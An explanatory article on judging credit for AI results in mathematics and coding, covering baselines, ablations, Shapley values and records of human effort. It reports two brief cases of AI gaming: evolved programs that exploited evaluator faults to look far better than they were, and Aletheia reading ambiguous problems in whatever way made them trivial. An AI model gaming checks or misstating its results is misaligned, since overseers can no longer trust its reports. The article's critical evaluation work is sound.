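| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

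Sequential sampling, a few lines of code that show the model some randomly chosen earlier programs, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 6 of the 9 problems and AlphaEvolve on 4. Independent sampling matched or beat them on 4 and 2, respectively. When the team ranked the three $20 methods on each problem, sequential sampling did about as well as the purpose-built ShinkaEvolve, with an average rank of 1.83 to ShinkaEvolve's 1.89. Independent sampling averaged 2.28.

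The baselines look less impressive when compared with the older records. Sequential sampling beat the older record on only four problems, the same four on which it matched AlphaEvolve, and fell short on the other five. Its worst result was on the kissing number problem, where it found 438 spheres against a known 592. Gideoni and colleagues explain that LLMs often write out an arrangement directly instead of extending a known construction. ShinkaEvolve did even worse, so a more elaborate loop did not help at this budget. AlphaEvolve's 593 may come mainly from its loop, a bigger budget or the way DeepMind's experts posed the problem, and this experiment can't separate these factors.

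AlphaEvolve probably had a budget of far more than $20 per problem, which makes the four matches more striking and the five shortfalls harder to interpret. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is also limited, because the team ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem. Running all three methods cost more than $70 per problem, which ruled out repeated runs.

They could say more about the reliability of the baselines, which produce many separate programs. If c of n sampled programs reach a target, the chance that a smaller budget of k programs includes at least one of them is

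1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 2 of 2,000 programs reached the target, for example, a budget of 1,000 would have about a 75% chance of success.

For circle packing, the team did repeat ShinkaEvolve, and the results show why the systems being compared need the same knowledge in their prompts. All three runs that started from a nearly empty program reached 2.63598. Two of the three that started from ShinkaEvolve's original program, which arranges the circles in rings and works out their best radii, did worse, so expert knowledge can evidently send a search in the wrong direction. With ShinkaEvolve's original hints added, all three runs succeeded again.

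The baselines were also competitive outside mathematics. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Gideoni and colleagues also used search systems to design harnesses, but the harnesses overfitted the small sets of questions used to choose them.

### A better formulation of the uncertainty inequality

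All the methods stopped at 0.3521 on the uncertainty inequality, which could mean that 0.3521 is the true answer or that the formulation allowed nothing better. Gideoni and colleagues changed the formulation to test which explanation was right.

The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. If f is symmetric about zero, and neither f nor f̂ is positive at zero, the product A(f) × A(f̂) cannot fall below some constant C. Nobody knows the exact value of C, but every function that meets these conditions gives an upper bound on it, so the task is to find a function with a small product.

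AlphaEvolve used a formulation that mathematicians had published in 2017. It builds f from four standard polynomials, the Hermite polynomials H₀, H₄, H₈ and H₁₂:

f(x) = [α₀H₀(y) + α₁H₄(y) + α₂H₈(y) + α₃H₁₂(y)] × e^(−πx²), where y = √(2π) × x.

Every function of this form is its own Fourier transform, so the product is A(f)². The search has to choose the coefficients α so that f(0) = 0 and A(f) is small.

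With only two terms, we can calculate the bound by hand. H₀ is 1 and H₄(y) is 16y⁴ − 48y² + 12, so f(0) = 0 requires α₀ = −12α₁. The polynomial is then a multiple of y²(y² − 3), which stops being negative at y² = 3, or x² = 3/(2π), so the bound is about 0.477. The mathematicians got 0.3523 with four terms, and AlphaEvolve found slightly better coefficients that lowered the bound to 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the usual versions cause numerical errors at high orders. With this formulation and the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound by 0.0002, and the new formulation lowered it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much. (The published figures are rounded, so the true ratio could be somewhat different.)

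The search loop deserves less credit because three quite different loops reached the same number before the change and the same better number after it. The remaining credit goes to the model, which wrote the optimization code in every case, and to the people who chose the formulation. The experiment can't show how to divide it between them because all three methods used the same model and formulation. That would require an ablation, such as swapping in a weaker model.

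The formulation was built into the evaluator, which none of these loops could change, although adding more terms is a fairly natural idea that a model might well have suggested if asked. This is also only one problem, and the kissing number results give no reason to think that every loop would do equally well on that one.

### Simpler rules for FunSearch's bin packing

The choice of baseline also affects how we read FunSearch's results on online bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. DeepMind compared FunSearch's rules with established ones such as Best Fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch's rules used fewer bins, and *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) confirms the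 advantage over Best Fit on four standard datasets.

Best Fit is a general rule, however, while FunSearch tuned its rules to particular distributions of item sizes. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, built a fairer baseline, a simple rule tuned to the same distributions. In one of them, items range from 20 to 100 and each bin holds 150. Once a bin has less than 20 left, no item can ever fill the gap. Their rule uses two thresholds, a and b:

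1. If the item would leave a gap of a or less in some bin, choose the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, choose the first bin where it would leave a gap of at least b.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

The best thresholds were a = 5 and b = 24. With these, the rule would not put an item of 45 into a bin with 60 left, because 15 units would go to waste. On average, this rule did 2.71% better than Best Fit and 0.71% better than FunSearch's rule. On FunSearch's other distribution, a similar rule beat FunSearch's by 0.12%. All of Herrmann and Pallez's experiments, including the tuning, can run in a few minutes on a laptop.

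They found no earlier research on these particular distributions, so FunSearch had not beaten a record that specialists had tried and failed to improve. But their own rule doesn't show what people would have done without FunSearch, because they worked out its two thresholds by studying the rules that LLMs had produced. They also concede that knowing something better than Best Fit existed may have helped.

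*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best Fit came first overall and one of FunSearch's rules came second. The rule FunSearch had evolved for its other distribution came last on every dataset. This is compatible with DeepMind's results, since DeepMind was not using FunSearch to find a general rule, but a claim to have beaten Best Fit should therefore specify the distribution.

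### Matching results without a language model

Some baselines contain no language model. AlphaEvolve packed 11 hexagons with sides of 1 into a larger hexagon with sides of 3.9301, and 12 into one with sides of 3.9419. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) reduced these to 3.9245 and 3.9417 with general-purpose optimization software. A typical run took up to about four hours on one processor core. Johann Schellhorn had already refined AlphaEvolve's hexagon packings. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, he noticed that AlphaEvolve had surprisingly not made its final construction fully symmetric.

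The optimization software replaces the language model and the search loop, but people still have to formulate the problem. Berthold and colleagues had to write algebraic conditions that keep two rotated hexagons from overlapping. In a test on 750 polygon problems, adding a logically redundant rule about the minimum distance between centres raised the number for which the solvers found packings from 416 to 734. Two of the five authors work for FICO, which sells one of the solvers, but the team published the packings, so anyone can check them.

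The evidence on matrix multiplication is weaker. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method by transforming its solution with extra matrices that cancel out. This changes the coefficients but not the number of multiplications. The improvement is useful, but because it starts from AlphaEvolve's solution, it doesn't show that anyone would have reached 48 without AlphaEvolve. A footnote in the paper is more relevant to credit because it mentions an earlier announcement of a similar result.

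A system's own log sometimes contains the baseline. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports breaking ten Packomania records, for between 101 and 114 circles, at an LLM cost of $27.72. But its results table shows that the starting program, which used standard optimization methods, had already broken all ten before the loop spent anything on the LLM. The next 14 iterations raised the total score by about 1%. The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was 5.055, below the 5.164 for 101 circles, so adding one tiny circle to the 101-circle packing would have beaten it.

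### What counts as the same budget

Many studies set budgets by the number of proposals, meaning candidate programs, but results can also depend on how a system divides those proposals between more runs and longer runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 proposals each. On a task about planning cheap data transfers, EvoX ranked last on single runs but first on the best of 40. On circle packing, one EvoX run scored 2.614 on average, well below the old human record, while the best of 40 reached 2.636. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, which could likewise have made it look better or worse than it is.

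Proposals also differ in how many tokens they use. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and grows as the search proceeds, while an independent sample needs only the problem description. In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000. Comparing the two methods at the same number of proposals therefore gave evolution nearly six times as much computing on average.

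With equal tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of system and task. It was 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. These figures exclude programs that exploited faults in the evaluator. One such program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions but seemed to do five times as well as independent sampling.

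An advantage under 5% can still determine whether a system sets a record. On circle packing, two of the three systems beat independent sampling by 4% at equal tokens, while AlphaEvolve improved on the old record by only 0.07%. The comparison stopped while the evolutionary runs were still improving and independent sampling had almost levelled off, so it probably understates what evolution can do with more compute. The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, and the size of the advantage varied with the model.

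*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) helps to explain where evolution's advantage comes from. It separates two things that most loops combine, building on the best candidate so far and showing the model feedback about failures. Yang and Shi preregistered 1,750 runs in which a model improved prompts or short programs. With the same number of evaluations, editing the best candidate so far gave accuracy 24 percentage points higher than returning to the original each time. The advantage was still 16 points when runs that built on the best candidate showed the model only four failures and runs that returned to the original summarized every failure. Yang and Shi acknowledge that several of the tasks favour inheritance because they require the model to collect hidden rules one by one.

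*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested a loop that makes a model state hypotheses, predict results and explain its errors while designing software to find patterns in DNA. Seven of ten versions of the loop failed to beat independent samples from the same model. The full version scored lower than the independent samples and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt. Like sequential sampling, it included some earlier work and left out nearly everything else.

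Evolution sometimes clearly beats independent prompting at an equal number of proposals. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had a model write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. They scored the programs on unseen data, with 0% set by a simple baseline and 100% by a reference with access to the true state of the network. Independent prompting reached 16.3%, evolution from scratch 32.1%, and evolution from a supplied starting program 51.0%. The starting program added 18.9 points, slightly more than the 15.8 that evolution from scratch gained over independent prompting. Because the budget counted proposals rather than tokens, some of those 15.8 points may come from the longer prompts that evolution uses.

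## Dividing credit by removing and swapping parts

An assessor can swap out parts other than the search loop, including the model. The weakest experiment is to remove one part and measure the drop in score. Replacing the part with a plain version is better, because the system keeps running. Testing every combination of several models and several harnesses is the most informative but requires the most runs.

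### Removing one part

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, built a small harness for medical tasks, with parts they could switch off one at a time. One part summarizes the older history when it becomes too long for the model to read. Switching it off cut the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, from 0.44 to 0.05 on tasks that involve using hospital and insurance websites. Another part keeps a written plan in front of the model. Removing it cut the score of GPT-OSS-120B, also an open model, from 0.18 to about zero on the same tasks but made no difference to Qwen's score. The plan's value therefore depends on which model uses it.

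An ablation can also miss a part's value if the part wasn't needed during the test. The ready-made harnesses that Wang and colleagues studied summarized in only 2–5% of episodes, so removing summarization would have changed little. The researchers gave their own harness a smaller reading limit so that it would need the summaries. When an ablation shows no effect, it is worth checking whether the part ran.

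Another weakness of removing parts one at a time is that it tests each part only alongside all the others. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with all 32 combinations of five common harness parts: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining several facts, the full set scored 0.177 on average over ten runs, and 0.181 without reflection. Removing only reflection would therefore suggest that it hardly matters. But tools alone scored 0.233, higher than the full set, and adding reflection to them lowered the score to 0.193. In single runs with stronger models, reflection helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had tools, and the extra parts made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5.

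### Replacing a part with a plain version

We learn little from removing an essential part, such as the model or the evaluator. *AEL (2026)*, a paper on agents that revise their own harness, calculates a part's credit as the score with that part minus the score with its default version. The FunSearch team made a similar comparison when they replaced the language model with a program that made random edits.

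The result of a swap depends on how good the replacement is. In one test, Wang and colleagues hid the tools behind a search function instead of listing them for the model. Qwen found the tools but tried to call them by name, which the new interface rejected. This happened in 95 of 96 episodes of medical calculation, and the model used three times as many tokens to reach the same score. The test therefore measures the awkwardness of the search function as much as the value of the original list.

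Google DeepMind used a replacement to test Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from February 2026. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its main loop, in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for errors and a reviser corrects them. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset number of attempts. All three parts call a Gemini model and work in ordinary language, so Aletheia has no proof checker like Lean to catch the verifier's mistakes.

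The verifier is separate because the model found flaws it had missed while writing when it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look well supported. Aletheia can also search the web, but some of the credit for this belongs to the model, because obvious made-up citations became much rarer only after extensive training in using the tools, not with internet access alone.

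For the ablation, the team replaced Aletheia with Deep Think, a Google system that runs on the same base model and explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Deep Think has its own harness, so the comparison measures only what Aletheia's harness adds beyond Deep Think's. The test used 13 problems posed by Paul Erdős that Aletheia had solved, out of 700 it had tried. Deep Think solved 8, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia did.

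Sorting the 13 problems by what Aletheia had done shows where the difference lies.

| Aletheia's result | Problems | Solved by Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| New solution to all or part of the problem | 4 | 3 |
| Own solution, but people later found one already published | 4 | 4 |
| Found that a solution was already published | 5 | 1 |

Deep Think solved 7 of the 8 problems for which Aletheia had produced its own argument. It did badly only where Aletheia had found a published answer. These numbers are small, but they suggest that literature search accounts for more of the gap than the verifier does. The description of the ablation does not specify whether Deep Think could search the web.

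Feng and colleagues also gave Deep Think the prompts behind five research papers that Aletheia had helped with. Deep Think reproduced Aletheia's help on three of them, using a similar total amount of computing. One of these successes was a weaker bound than Aletheia's, and another was only an approximate repeat because the original exchange was too messy to copy. Deep Think failed on all three prompts for the paper whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia, and on the more important of two prompts for the remaining paper.

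Testing only on problems that the full system has solved biases the comparison in its favor. Aletheia is guaranteed to score 13 out of 13, while Deep Think could fail any of the problems. Suppose two equally good systems each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 26 problems. The first will solve about 13, and the second will solve only 6 or 7 of those 13. An assessor who looked only at the first system's successes would wrongly conclude that it was twice as good. Deep Think might also have solved some of the problems that Aletheia missed.

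Aletheia's own results show how large this effect could be. The team ran it twice, with a different base model each time, on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems. One run solved five problems, and the other solved three of those five. That is 60%, about the same as Deep Think's 8 out of 13. The change of base model makes this comparison less clear, but a second run of Aletheia might well have missed some of the 13 Erdős problems too.

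Running both systems several times on a random sample of the 700 problems would remove the bias. A benchmark of 30 olympiad-level problems gives better evidence for the harness, because the problems weren't chosen based on whether Aletheia had solved them. Aletheia scored 93% on it without tools, higher than Deep Think scored with the same base model at any computing budget tested.

### A two-by-two example

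Replacing the harness around one model doesn't show how much the harness would help another model. The smallest experiment that can show this tests two models, each with and without the harness. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 30 |
| New model | 40 | 80 |

The harness adds 20 points to the old model and 40 to the new one. The model upgrade adds 30 points without the harness and 50 with it. Together they add 70 points. If we assign credit by removing each improvement from the finished system, the harness gets 40 points and the upgrade gets 50, which is 20 more than the actual gain. If we instead add each one separately to the old model, they get 20 and 30, which is 20 less than the actual gain. Those 20 points are the *interaction*, the extra gain from using the new model and the harness together.

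The Shapley value divides the interaction by averaging over every order in which someone could have added the parts. The upgrade adds 30 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 40. The harness adds 20 or 40, so its share is 30, and the two shares now add up to 70. In general, for n parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in that set, and v(S) is the gain from using only those parts. The fraction with factorials is the weight on each term, equal to the proportion of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. With two parts, both weights are ½.

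Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that this is the only formula that meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total gain;
- two parts that add the same amount to every combination get the same share;
- a part that never changes the score gets nothing;
- if an overall score is the sum of two tests, each part's share is the sum of its shares on those tests.

These conditions are reasonable rules for dividing a prize, which is why people have applied them to AI agents. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value (2025)* uses the formula to credit modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. A share is negative when a part lowers the score on average across the combinations, as planning did in Liu's experiment. Its share was −0.029, compared with +0.177 for tools.

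But the 30 points credited to the harness are an average of its effects on two different models, not a causal fact that an experiment could establish. An experiment can test the effect on one model, such as whether adding the harness to the new model raises its score from 40 to 80. Users want to know the effect on the model they own or can afford, which is 40 points for the new model and 20 for the old one.

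The shares also depend on how the assessor counts the parts. Suppose the harness consists of a verifier and a reviser, each useless without the other. If we count them as two parts instead of one, the formula gives the model upgrade 36.7 points instead of 40, and the verifier and reviser 16.7 each. The harness's total credit rises by more than three points, although the system and its scores haven't changed. The interaction between model and harness also depends on whether we measure gains in points or as ratios. The harness adds more points to the new model's score than to the old model's, but it triples the old model's score and only doubles the new model's.

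### One harness, three models

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, provide a real example with olympiad problems. They wrote a harness by hand that uses one model as both solver and verifier:

1. The model writes a solution, following a prompt that stresses rigour.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. With a different prompt, it checks the solution step by step and lists any errors and gaps.
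4. It can review this list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps failing.

With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The comparison without the harness came from MathArena, an independent evaluation project that had each model write 32 solutions per problem and pick its best one for human grading.

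| Model | Best of 32 solutions | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

If we count five of six as 83.3%, the Shapley formula splits the gain from bare Grok-4 to GPT-5 with the harness into about 54 points for the harness and 8 for the change of model. This probably understates the difference between the models. All three failed on Problem 6, so we can't tell from this test whether the harness helped one model more than another.

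Some of the harness's 54-point gain also comes from extra computing. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, which Huang and Yang say is too few for a typical olympiad problem. Their second step helps partly by giving the model up to 32,768 more. The 32 separate solutions in the comparison also used a lot of computing, but none could build on another. Huang and Yang report running their procedure "some number of times" on each problem, so we can't match the two computing budgets.

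In the first experiments, the prompts included human hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Gemini later solved both problems without the hints and with nothing else changed, but it needed more computation. This is a good use of simple removal because it shows that the hints helped but were not necessary.

MathArena then ran the public code on a university competition held after its release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the harness and 57.7% without it. This result is more convincing than the olympiad score because an outside group ran the test and nobody could have adjusted the harness to fit the problems.

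### How much of the variation each part explains

Larger grids usually report how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the harness. In the invented example, the four scores average 40. The two models average 20 and 60, each 20 points from the overall average. The scores without and with the harness average 25 and 55, each 15 points away. Summing the squares of these distances over the four scores gives 1,600 for the model and 900 for the harness. The total variation is 2,600, which leaves 100 for the interaction. The shares are therefore 62%, 35% and 4%. Squaring gives larger effects more weight, so an interaction worth 20 of the 70 points looks negligible.

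Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in two harnesses on tasks from eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) each tested three models in three harnesses on coding tasks. The shares in the last row were calculated from the nine average scores Zhang and colleagues published.

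| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18%, from repeated runs |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | 41.4% | 1.5% | Not given | About 57%, mostly domain and scope |
| Dan and colleagues | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | About 97%, including 32% for the task |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% | Not included |

Dan and colleagues' figures are tiny because they count every individual pass or failure, which depends mostly on the task and on chance. If we leave out the effects of task and chance, the model accounts for 80% of what remains, the harness for 9% and the interaction between them for 11%. This is similar to the pattern in the medical study.

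Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, and much of the difference comes from their choice of models and harnesses. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. Their harnesses ranged from a bare loop to one with self-checks, error recovery and the ability to return to earlier states. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models released more than a year apart, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in two standard harnesses. Their 41.4% is also the share of variance attributed to reasoning ability, which they measured with a separate set of questions. A share of variance therefore depends on the models and harnesses tested, and we can't apply it to a different system.

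Ranges are also hard to compare when the groups differ in size, because a larger group usually spans a wider range. *Agents' Last Exam (2026)* reports that the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 percentage points, while those of five harnesses with GPT-5.5 spanned 4.9 and those of three with Claude Opus 4.7 spanned 7.2. If the scores followed a bell curve, 16.8 points among twelve models would correspond to about 12 among five or 9 among three. The range across models is still wider than the range across harnesses after this adjustment, but only narrowly in the comparison with Claude.

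Most such comparisons also don't control for chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three popular coding harnesses and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Harnesses often differed mainly in cost, which varied by a factor of three to four for one model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, similarly found that success differed by 0–8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

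Some pairings of model and harness do matter. In Liu and Han's study, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one model, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. With another model and a different set of tasks, it scored 14 points higher than one of those two. *PolyWorkBench (2026)* found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 scored about the same in all four harnesses tested.

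It is unclear whether weaker models depend more on their harness. *Finding the Right Fit (2026)* cites an earlier benchmark that found they do, but the Claude result shows that a very strong model can also be sensitive to its harness. More harness can also hurt performance. On one group of tasks in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA (2026)*, a harness that clearly helped the reference model made Claude Haiku do worse.

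These studies used ready-made harnesses on benchmarks with many tasks. A custom harness for a single mathematical problem could easily deserve a larger share of the credit, and that share is harder to measure. Feng and colleagues point out that research problems are effectively "single use", because once somebody publishes the answer, a system with internet access can look it up. The best time to run the comparison is therefore before the announcement.

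Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses while holding the other conditions constant. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks would detect a 5-point difference about four times in five.

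## Counting human effort, guidance and failed attempts

Ablations don't measure the work people do around a run, such as choosing the problem, steering the system, sorting its outputs and writing up the result. Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at UCLA, steered ChatGPT heavily while using it to prove that an optimization method from 1983 converges. ChatGPT kept giving incorrect proofs, so Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. According to Quanta Magazine, a simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and the full result took a few more days.

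People may still have work to do after an AI system finds a proof on its own. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a Lean proof that the AI system Aristotle found autonomously. ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the explanation, and the human author checked all of it by hand. People wrote the final versions of the research papers based on Aletheia's work, because Feng and colleagues hold that only humans can be accountable for a paper's contents.

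### An effort sheet

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states its conjecture about AI's mathematical ability as a template with blanks: some AI tool will accomplish some research tasks "at some expense", with some level of human supervision and some success rate. An effort sheet fills in these blanks for a particular result.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Person-hours by expertise | Hours spent by subject experts, other mathematicians and engineers, including time spent choosing problems and writing up |
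| Interventions | How many times people stepped in during the run, and exactly what they told the system |
| Problems tried | Every problem the system received, including those it failed to solve |
| Runs per problem | All attempts, including abandoned ones and those with earlier versions of the model |
| Outputs read | How many candidate answers people read, and how many they rejected |
| Computing | Tokens, money or chip time for all the runs, not just the successful one |

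Software can keep some of these records automatically. AutoMath, the program behind *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026), looks for open problems itself and keeps a registry of those it has attempted.

Counting only hours is misleading because one sentence from an expert can decide the result. Marc Lackenby, an Oxford mathematician, used DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician on an open problem about finite groups. AI Beat (2026) reports that the system wrote a proof and one of its own agents found a gap, which Lackenby saw how to fill. The system completed the proof only after his contribution, which would look tiny in a record of hours alone.

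Counting hours can also exaggerate the human share. For a paper on counting arrangements of gas molecules, Aletheia supplied the high-level strategy, and two mathematicians spent a long time turning it into a rigorous proof. In some parts, they kept only Aletheia's statements and wrote their own proofs.

The content of each intervention is therefore the most important entry on the sheet. "Put this in LaTeX" and "try induction" are both single messages, but only the second contains mathematical advice. Anthropic (2026) likewise distinguishes solving a problem from carrying out "a well-hinted proof strategy".

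### Aletheia's 700 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues' study of Aletheia's work on Erdős problems is unusually useful because they published the failures too. In December 2025, they gave the system all 700 problems then marked as open in an online database.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 | Who narrowed it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% | |
| Candidate solutions | 212 | 30% | Aletheia's verifier |
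| Candidates that people could grade | 200 | 29% | Mathematicians, who marked 12 as ambiguous |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% | Mathematicians |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% | Mathematicians, including subject experts |
| New autonomous solutions | 4 | 0.6% | Subject experts, who compared them with the literature |

Two of the four new solutions answered only one part of a problem with several parts. The other nine correct answers were already in the literature.

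The grading took longer than the search. Aletheia ran from 2 to 9 December. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, had essentially finished a quick first sort by 21 December. A smaller group of experts then checked the remaining solutions carefully, corrected minor errors in some and consulted outsiders when they were unsure whether a result was new. The study doesn't report hours worked, but even half an hour for each of the 212 candidates would have meant 106 hours for the first sort alone.

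These graders added few mathematical ideas, but the results would have been nearly useless without their grading. Of the 200 gradable candidates, 137 were fundamentally flawed. A candidate picked at random had a 6.5% chance of correctly answering the intended problem, and a 2% chance of doing so with a new answer.

A proof checker could have removed the flawed arguments, but not the 50 valid answers to questions Erdős had not meant to ask. Identifying those required someone who knew what the problems were supposed to mean. Aletheia tended to interpret ambiguous problems in whichever way made them easiest to answer, which often made the solution trivial.

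If DeepMind had published only the last number, the reported result would have been "AI autonomously solves four open Erdős problems". This is accurate, apart from the two partial solutions, but it suggests that the system can usually solve such problems. DeepMind reported all 700 problems, and The Decoder ran a headline saying that the AI occasionally solves what humans can't and mostly gets everything else wrong. That overstates how often Aletheia was wrong, because it offered no solution to 488 of the problems. Declining to answer saves experts the time they would spend checking a wrong answer.

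Even the final count of new solutions can change. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) says the study found five apparently new solutions and eight already in the literature, while Feng and colleagues' March version lists four and nine. They call their classification "an upper bound on novelty", since someone may still find an earlier solution. A passing remark in a 1981 paper turned out to answer one of the 13 problems, and another problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. The team's experts thought none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself.

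### Successes without a denominator

Most announcements give much less information about failures. Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". This gap in reporting affects both repeated runs on one problem, the kind in which FunSearch succeeded 4 times out of 140, and single runs on many problems.

Aletheia produced the mathematics in its best-known result, a paper on constants called eigenweights, with no human intervention. That paper and two others grew out of successes in a wider test on research problems, and Aletheia made no autonomous progress on most of those problems. "No human intervention" describes only the successful run, so a reader who wants to know how often to expect such a run also needs to know how many problems the wider test included.

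In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics preprints. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company's model produced results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it attempted. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions, so the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted, by the company's count. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

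Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result including failures was about 11 times higher. The sheet's entries for human input are mostly blank because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

### Guidance in First Proof

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released *First Proof*, a set of ten research questions that they had solved but not published. This provided a chance to compare different systems on the same new problems. Most of the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps in larger works, with proofs of about five pages or less. The mathematicians had tried about 20 questions on public models before choosing these ten, and they kept their answers encrypted until the week-long challenge ended.

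| | Aletheia | OpenAI's internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Help during the run | None; people pasted in the original statements unmodified | Suggestions to retry promising strategies; requests to expand or clarify proofs after expert feedback |
| Attempts | Two runs, with different base models | Several versions of a model still in training; sometimes the best of "a few attempts" |
| Who chose the answers | A prompt fixed in advance filtered each run; experts then judged both | People chose among attempts for some problems |
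| Judged correct | Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 | Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 |

Aletheia's six successes are by majority expert judgement. The experts were unanimous on five, but only five of the seven consulted on Problem 8 rated the solution correct. Both runs offered answers to the same six problems, and either run alone would have given four or five correct answers and one or two wrong ones.

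In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI describes "limited human supervision" and admits that its process was not as clean as a proper evaluation. It first thought its solution to Problem 2 was probably correct, then withdrew that judgement. It lists the kinds of help it gave, but not how often or on which problems. An appendix gives examples meant to simulate the staff's interactions with the model, but a transcript would be more useful to an auditor. Asking for a clearer proof may add no mathematics, while telling a model which of its earlier strategies looked fruitful can save it from many dead ends.

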